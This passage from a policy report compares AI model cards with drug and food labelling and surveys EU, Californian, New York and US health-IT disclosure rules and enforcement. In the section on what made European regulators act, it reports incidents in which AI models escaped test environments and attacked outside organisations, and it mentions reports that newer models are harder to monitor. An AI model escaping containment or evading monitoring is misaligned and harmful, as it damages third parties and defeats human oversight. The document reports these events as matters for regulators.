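
A specific figure can also mislead if readers don't know the baseline. In the 1990s British regulators warned that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk was still lower than in pregnancy, but many women switched pills or stopped taking them, and studies reported more conceptions and abortions afterwards. Piening and colleagues describe how this "pill scare" led to a long debate about presenting risk. Similarly, if a model card reports twice as many errors for one dialect as for another, a deployer needs to know whether the higher rate is two in a thousand or two in ten.

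Repeating the warnings seems to have mattered with cisapride, a stomach drug that could disturb the heart's rhythm, especially when taken with certain other medicines. The manufacturer's letters to American doctors in 1995 and 1996 had little effect, but later letters, from 1998, had more. *Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022* describes how prescribing often drifts back after the initial caution, so regulators sometimes need to issue several alerts. A model card, by contrast, can reach most deployers only once, on the day they download the model.

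*Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* found that after warnings about this diabetes drug, its use fell most among patients who took nothing else for their diabetes and least among those who took it with at least two other drugs. The new guidelines gave no reason to treat this second group differently, but these patients had probably run out of other options. Deployers are better placed in this respect, since most can choose among many models.

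But a deployer's alternatives may look safer than they are. The FDA can require the same warning on every drug in a class, as it did with antidepressants, so no manufacturer gains by omitting it. Model makers face no such rule, so a warning about one model can lead a hurried deployer to choose a worse one whose card has no figures, much as doctors could switch to haloperidol.

The largest effects came when somebody could refuse the product. Withdrawal from sale is the extreme case, but Spanish health authorities tried milder measures with fast-acting fentanyl, a strong opioid for sudden cancer pain that doctors were prescribing for other pain. In the Valencia region, weekly prescriptions for pain unrelated to cancer fell from about 1,800 to 1,400 between 2015 and 2018. *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl* attributes the decline to two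 regional reviews of patients' medication, the second of which also made off-label prescribing more cumbersome. Prescriptions began to rise again soon after the second review ended. A national safety warning did not visibly reduce them. In Tenerife, too, the first alert did little, and use dropped sharply only when the authorities introduced stricter measures.

Software can add a small obstacle of this kind. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed systems that warn doctors on screen while they write a prescription. Prescribing improved in 8 of 13 randomised trials. Only three trials reported what happened to patients, and two of those found a benefit.

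A deployer often does by itself the jobs that doctors, pharmacists and hospitals divide among themselves for drugs. The insurance company that wants to sort complaints could imitate this separation by letting its compliance department block a model until somebody has addressed the warnings in its card, but a shop with five employees has no separate department to do this.

### Food labels and what manufacturers changed

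Drug research offers little evidence on whether makers improve a product because they have to disclose its faults, since a company can't easily alter a molecule. Food manufacturers can change a recipe, and *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2018) estimated the effects of labels on both manufacturers and consumers. It combined 60 studies from 11 countries, covering menus as well as packets.

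| Outcome | Average effect of labelling (95% confidence interval) | Number of results combined |
|---|---|---|
| Energy that people consumed | −6.6% (−8.8% to −4.4%) | 31 |
| Total fat that people consumed | −10.6% (−17.7% to −3.5%) | 13 |
| Vegetables that people ate | +13.5% (2.4% to 24.6%) | 5 |
| Sodium in products | −8.9% (−17.3% to −0.6%) | 4 |
| Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% (−91.1% to −37.5%) | 3 |

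The fall in trans fat, an industrial fat that raises the risk of heart disease, is by far the largest effect. It also benefits shoppers who never read a label. Manufacturers reduced the sodium in their products too, but World Obesity's *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors*, a summary of the same research, notes that labelling did not significantly change how much sodium people consumed.

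This is the best quantitative support for the view that disclosure works mainly by changing what manufacturers do, but the trans fat figure comes from only three results. Manufacturers also had other reasons to remove trans fat, because its reputation was worsening and some governments were restricting it. They could replace it with other fats without changing the product much. Sodium is harder to replace because people like the taste, and manufacturers cut it by far less.

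A model's faults probably vary in the same way. If every card had to report how often attacks hidden in emails succeed, makers would have a number to compete on and some known ways to improve it. Bias in advice to customers has no agreed unit, so a maker can't report it the way a food manufacturer reports grams of fat. Shangguan and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of voluntary and compulsory food labels, which is weak evidence against the idea that disclosure needs legal force. But even a voluntary food label usually reports a standard quantity that a rival or a laboratory can check.

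### Proposals to label AI like a drug

Medical researchers have already proposed AI labels based on drug labels. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (2020), Sendak and colleagues designed a one-page "Model Facts" label so that doctors and nurses who see a model's output would know "how, when, how not, and when not" to use it. Their example is a model at Duke University Hospital that estimates whether a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, within the next four hours.

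The label names the hospital and the model version, describes the patients and data, and reports how the model performed. It also explains that after an alert, a nurse should review the patient with a doctor, who decides on treatment. The warnings are as specific as the contraindications on a drug label. According to one, staff should not use the model in intensive care without further evaluation, because its makers did not train or test it on patients there. The paper proposes this format but doesn't test whether it changes decisions.

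*Using labels to limit AI misuse in health* (Nsoesie and Ghassemi, 2024) follows the FDA's headings more closely. Its "responsible use" label would list approved uses, possible side effects and "ingredients", meaning the data behind the model. Ghassemi told MIT News that the label should state the time, place and manner of intended use. A hospital would want to know, for example, whether the training data were collected during the Covid-19 pandemic, when medical practice was unusual. Ghassemi also expects labels to influence developers, since nobody would want to disclose that they had trained a model only on conversations with men.

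One objection to drug-style labels is that a general-purpose model has no single indication. The Duke label works because its model makes one prediction about one kind of patient in one hospital. No maker could run trials for everything that people do with GPT-6 or Muse Spark. Supporters of drug-style labels can answer that each use should have its own label. The insurance company's complaint sorter has an indication (English-language emails from policyholders) and could have contraindications (threats of self-harm, which must go straight to a person). Only the company can write most of that label, but it would still need the maker to disclose the model's ingredients, which the company can't discover by testing.

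A model's settings are somewhat like a drug's dose, because they change how well the model works. OpenAI's scores in Yoruba at different levels of reasoning, for example, are much like results at different doses. But there is no standard way to use a model. Two deployers can choose the same settings but write different instructions, connect different software and get different failures.

A harder problem is that AI models change faster than researchers can study them. The FDA could rely on 17 trials of antipsychotics because the drugs stayed the same during the research. Meta released its first Muse model in April 2026 and had added several more by November. A label based on comparable evidence would usually describe a model that its maker had already replaced. Sendak and colleagues put a version number and dates on their label, so staff can at least see when it no longer matches the software.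 This helps a hospital that controls its own updates or a company with a downloaded copy of Llama, but not a deployer whose supplier changes a model on its own servers without changing the name.

No regulator approves the text of an ordinary model card either. Nsoesie and Ghassemi's proposal depends on filling this gap, at least in medicine. Ghassemi wants makers and deployers to write the first version and somebody to validate its claims before anyone uses the model on patients, with health agencies involved. Cancer drug labels give some idea of what happens when the gap isn't filled. *A comparison of the labeling of antineoplastic and supportive medicines* found the highest share of boxed warnings in Japan, followed by the United States, where the rules are strict. China had the lowest share. Its manufacturers may add warnings voluntarily, but the rules don't clearly make anyone responsible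 for adding them.

Regulators' approval doesn't guarantee a correct label, though. The three countries agreed on whether a label should have a boxed warning in only 36% of cases. After the FDA warned that varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, was linked to serious psychiatric problems, its use in Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, fell by 38%. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* raises the possibility that the resulting drop in treatment harmed public health. In 2016, after a large trial, the FDA removed the boxed warning. It could correct the mistake because somebody had been required to run the trial, but few model makers are required to check whether their warnings are true.

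## What regulators require and what they do with the disclosures

No law examined here requires the maker of a general-purpose model to agree on its warnings with a regulator before release, as a drug company must before selling a drug. But since 2025 the European Union and several American authorities have told makers what they must document. Regulators have also started to investigate makers, mostly because of incidents.

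### What the EU AI Act entitles deployers to

Since August 2, 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to give the companies that build on them documentation that provides "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The Act calls these companies "downstream providers" and uses "deployer" for an organisation that uses a finished system. The insurance company that builds its own complaint sorter would be a downstream provider.

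The Act doesn't specify how much detail a good understanding requires. In the European Commission's text, *Annex XII* lists minimum contents, but limitations are not among them. The list includes the model's intended tasks, its licence and use policy, the largest input it accepts, and where its training and test data came from. The list corresponds to about four of the nine parts of a model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It has no equivalent of the other five, which include results for each group and caveats.

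A voluntary code of practice turns the list into a template, the *Model Documentation Form*, with boxes that show who is entitled to each item. Makers give deployers their items without being asked. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has to request its items, and national authorities get theirs through the AI Office.

| Item on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Deployers |
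|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, or forbidden ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Largest input the model accepts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Precise figure | Range | Range |
| General sources of the data, such as web pages or user data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Languages, regions and subjects in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steps taken against bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |

The furniture retailer that wants a Spanish-language assistant would therefore not learn from the form how much Spanish the model was trained on, although a regulator could find out. The form has no field for limitations or test results either. In the entry on uses, a maker can describe either intended or prohibited uses, so it can fill in the entry from its use policy without naming any task the model does badly.

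Deployers can ask for more information than the form gives. In the code's *Transparency Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, makers that sign promise to provide whatever else deployers need to understand the limitations relevant to their product, normally within 14 days of a request. The insurance company could ask how often the model misreads emails from people writing in their second language, and the answer could be more useful to it than the whole form. But the maker can withhold trade secrets, and it promises only to provide information, so a maker that has never tested such emails could reply that it doesn't know.

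The code only encourages makers to publish any of this, and some have not signed it. Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Makers that haven't signed still have to follow the Act, but they haven't promised to reply within 14 days.

The EU AI Act exempts the makers of many open-weight models from the duty to inform deployers. The exemption covers models under a free and open-source licence whose parameters, design and instructions for use are public, unless the model is advanced enough for the Act to class it as a "systemic risk". Most of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues studied have licences such as Apache 2.0, so the duty probably doesn't apply to many of their makers, whose model cards remain voluntary.

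### Who checks and what happens to makers that break the rules

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. Under *Article 101*, it can fine a maker up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any maker with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine makers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its questions.

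In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with model makers as its preferred tool, ahead of fines. If the talks aren't enough, it would turn to formal powers, which include testing a model and ordering its withdrawal from the market.

Checking many makers' documents would take a lot of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the EU AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on makers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims, such as those about test results.

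The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets deployers report a maker for missing documentation, and they can write in any official EU language. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that a deployer that got no useful answer about limitations used to have only its bargaining power. But the deployer has to give its name, the maker can see the file when defending itself, and the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the case. A small company may therefore hesitate to accuse a supplier it can't easily replace.

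The Act's more detailed rules on limitations apply to finished products in sensitive areas such as recruitment. Article 13 requires a company selling a CV filter, for example, to state the filter's accuracy, the known circumstances that could make it unsafe and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for products that other safety laws already cover. Until then, a deployer has one less legal reason to press its model's maker for such figures. The delay doesn't affect the maker's duties under Article 53.

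### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires makers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a transparency report when they release a new model. The threshold limits the law to the largest models. The report must include the supported languages, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and a model card or system card with this information is enough. Because the report is public, deployers can read the same document as everybody else.

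Makers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outsiders took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A maker that knows its model invents refund policies in Spanish does not have to disclose this, although a retailer using the model would learn whether the maker supports Spanish.

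Nobody approves these reports before publication. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the larger developers if they fail to publish them, make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or break their own published safety framework. Developers may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was amended and now closely follows California's law. It is due to apply from January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It gives makers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

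Both laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considers too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit gives makers some reason to doubt how long the duties will last.

### Predictive software in American hospitals

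The American rule closest to the original model card is the HTI-1 rule (2024), from the federal office for health information technology. It covers companies that sell certified electronic health records. If they supply predictive software with them, such as a tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, they must give hospital users a plain-language description of it.

The description must state the software's limitations, including uses and patient groups for which it is unsuitable, along with known risks, measures of performance, and what the company did to make the results fair. A doctor could learn from it that nobody had tested a sepsis tool on children. Private bodies authorised by the government check compliance, and a company that fails can lose its certification. Losing certification matters commercially because hospitals need certified records systems to avoid cuts to some federal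 payments.

Like the Duke label, the rule works partly because the software has a narrow purpose. But if a hospital buys a prediction tool from someone other than its records supplier, the rule doesn't require the supplier to obtain the same information about that tool.

In December 2025 the health department proposed abolishing what it called "model card" requirements, as part of a wider deregulation plan called HTI-5. The proposal came less than a year after companies had to start complying, and it would remove the duty that most resembled a good limitation section.

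| Rule | Who receives the information | Must it state limitations? | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Deployers; authorities on request | Yes in general terms, but the minimum list has no entry for them | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | The public | Only for catastrophic risks, and only from the larger makers | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
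| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The public and state authorities | Much as in California | New York's attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million |
| HTI-1 | Users of certified health records | Yes, including unsuitable uses and patients | Authorised certification bodies | Loss of certification |

### What made European regulators act

Regulators can require disclosures without acting on them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

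*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 makers. The questions on copyright and transparency were aimed especially at those that had neither joined voluntary talks nor published the summary of training data that the Act requires. If this account from a small Spanish trade site is right, some makers received questions because they had disclosed too little. But the training data summary is mainly useful to copyright holders, and a deployer would learn little from it about where the model fails.

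The more serious inquiries followed two incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Chinese article *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company's blog post.

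These disclosures got regulators' attention, but they were reports of things that had already happened to other organisations, unlike a model card's warnings about what might go wrong.

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin doesn't identify the documents, so the office's finding can't be treated as a judgment of the companies' published system cards. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how makers monitor the use of their models.

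Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Makers sometimes publish such findings in system cards, but Uuk doesn't trace the reports to one.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. It isn't clear that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents occurred during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks.

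### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, began its own inquiry in the summer of 2026. On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. It asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Curi's source, it also planned to make top AI executives testify about their products. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and their consumer-protection purpose to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

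Neither Curi nor CBS News mentions model cards or system cards, either as a reason for the inquiry or among the documents the FTC wants. A request about safeguards may well cover these cards, since makers describe their safeguards in them, but this is a guess. A series of incidents again reportedly prompted the inquiry.

Investigators could later compare the marketing materials they requested with a model card, for example if a company advertised a model as safe for children while its own tests showed otherwise. On the same day as the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Curi doesn't connect that case to a model card either.

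### Test results that reached lawmakers and buyers

System cards have influenced at least one law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom, cited findings from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own system cards as evidence that the danger of models helping novices make biological weapons had grown. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, then revised the bill in line with the report's recommendations. The system card findings were one piece of evidence among many, and the law might have passed without them.

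It also helps explain why SB 53 does so little for the furniture retailer. The results that reached lawmakers were about mass casualties, and so are the law's strictest disclosure requirements. Legislators are unlikely to give a low score in Yoruba the same attention.

Buyers could act on disclosed limitations without any new law. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain certain documents when they buy language models, including a use policy and model, system or data cards. The aim was to enforce the administration's policy against ideological bias in AI. An agency can refuse to buy from a maker that doesn't comply, which gives it more leverage than a small business has. But the requirement to provide a card isn't evidence that buyers reject models because of what they read in it, and public examples of that are hard to find.

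### The letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Politicians can complain about a late or missing model card even if regulators have no power to act. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other AI developers promised governments that they would be open about how they test their models for severe risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its promise.

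Google maintained that it was keeping its promises. It could argue that a release labelled experimental didn't need full documentation, although anyone could already use the model. The promises were voluntary, so the signatories could not fine Google or force it to publish anything, but they could embarrass it, which may matter to a company that sells to governments.

The letter was also more about the timing of the safety results than their use to deployers. A card published on release day can still omit what the insurance company needs to know. Under SB 53, a similar delay could now cost a model maker covered by the law up to $1 million. That is a tiny sum for a company of Google's size, so the publicity might still be the greater deterrent.

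### Whether liability makes disclosures franker

Supporters of liability argue that it gives model makers a reason to disclose known faults and a stronger reason to fix them. If a maker knows that its model gives dangerous advice about damaged heaters but doesn't mention it, and somebody is burned, a court is likely to judge that maker more harshly than one that gave a clear warning.

Opponents reply that liability also makes specific statements risky for the maker, because a claimant's lawyer can quote a published error rate as proof that the maker knew about the fault. A sentence such as "outputs may be inaccurate" is much less useful to the lawyer. SB 53 creates a similar problem because it penalises a large maker for breaking its own safety framework, and precise promises are easier to break.

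Research on company accounts offers some evidence for both arguments. Shareholders often sue when bad news makes a share price fall suddenly. *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (Skinner, 1994) found that American companies often announced poor earnings early, which fits the idea that they wanted to avoid such suits. But the companies tended to give figures for good news and describe bad news only in words. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies provided less information after shareholders sued them over their disclosures.

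Liability may therefore lead companies to disclose bad news sooner but more vaguely. The comparison with earnings is loose, since companies report earnings every quarter anyway and in a standard unit, while a model maker can often avoid measuring a fault at all. The evidence from AI is thinner and mostly favours the opponents. Rodriguez and colleagues name possible liability as an obstacle to disclosure inside companies, and most large makers publish their terms of use more readily than their risk results. Nobody has yet compared model cards from before and after a change in liability.

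Fear of lawsuits can also make warnings longer. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling*, Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011) counted an average of about 70 side effects on an American drug label. Lawsuits are only one possible reason for such long lists, but whatever the reason, doctors have to find the important risks in them.

The effect on candour depends on how much a warning protects the maker in court. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, covers software, and its preamble states that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A maker would therefore gain less from a catch-all disclaimer. It might also gain less from a frank warning, and so put its effort into fixing the fault. But the directive compensates injured people, not companies with business losses.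 If the complaint sorter causes the insurance company to lose customers, the company has to rely on its contract with the maker, and makers' standard terms usually exclude most such claims.

A maker can tell the AI Office confidentially about its efforts to reduce bias, without publishing anything a claimant could quote, and the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. But the insurance company never sees that answer, so it benefits only if the AI Office makes the maker fix a fault or warn its customers.
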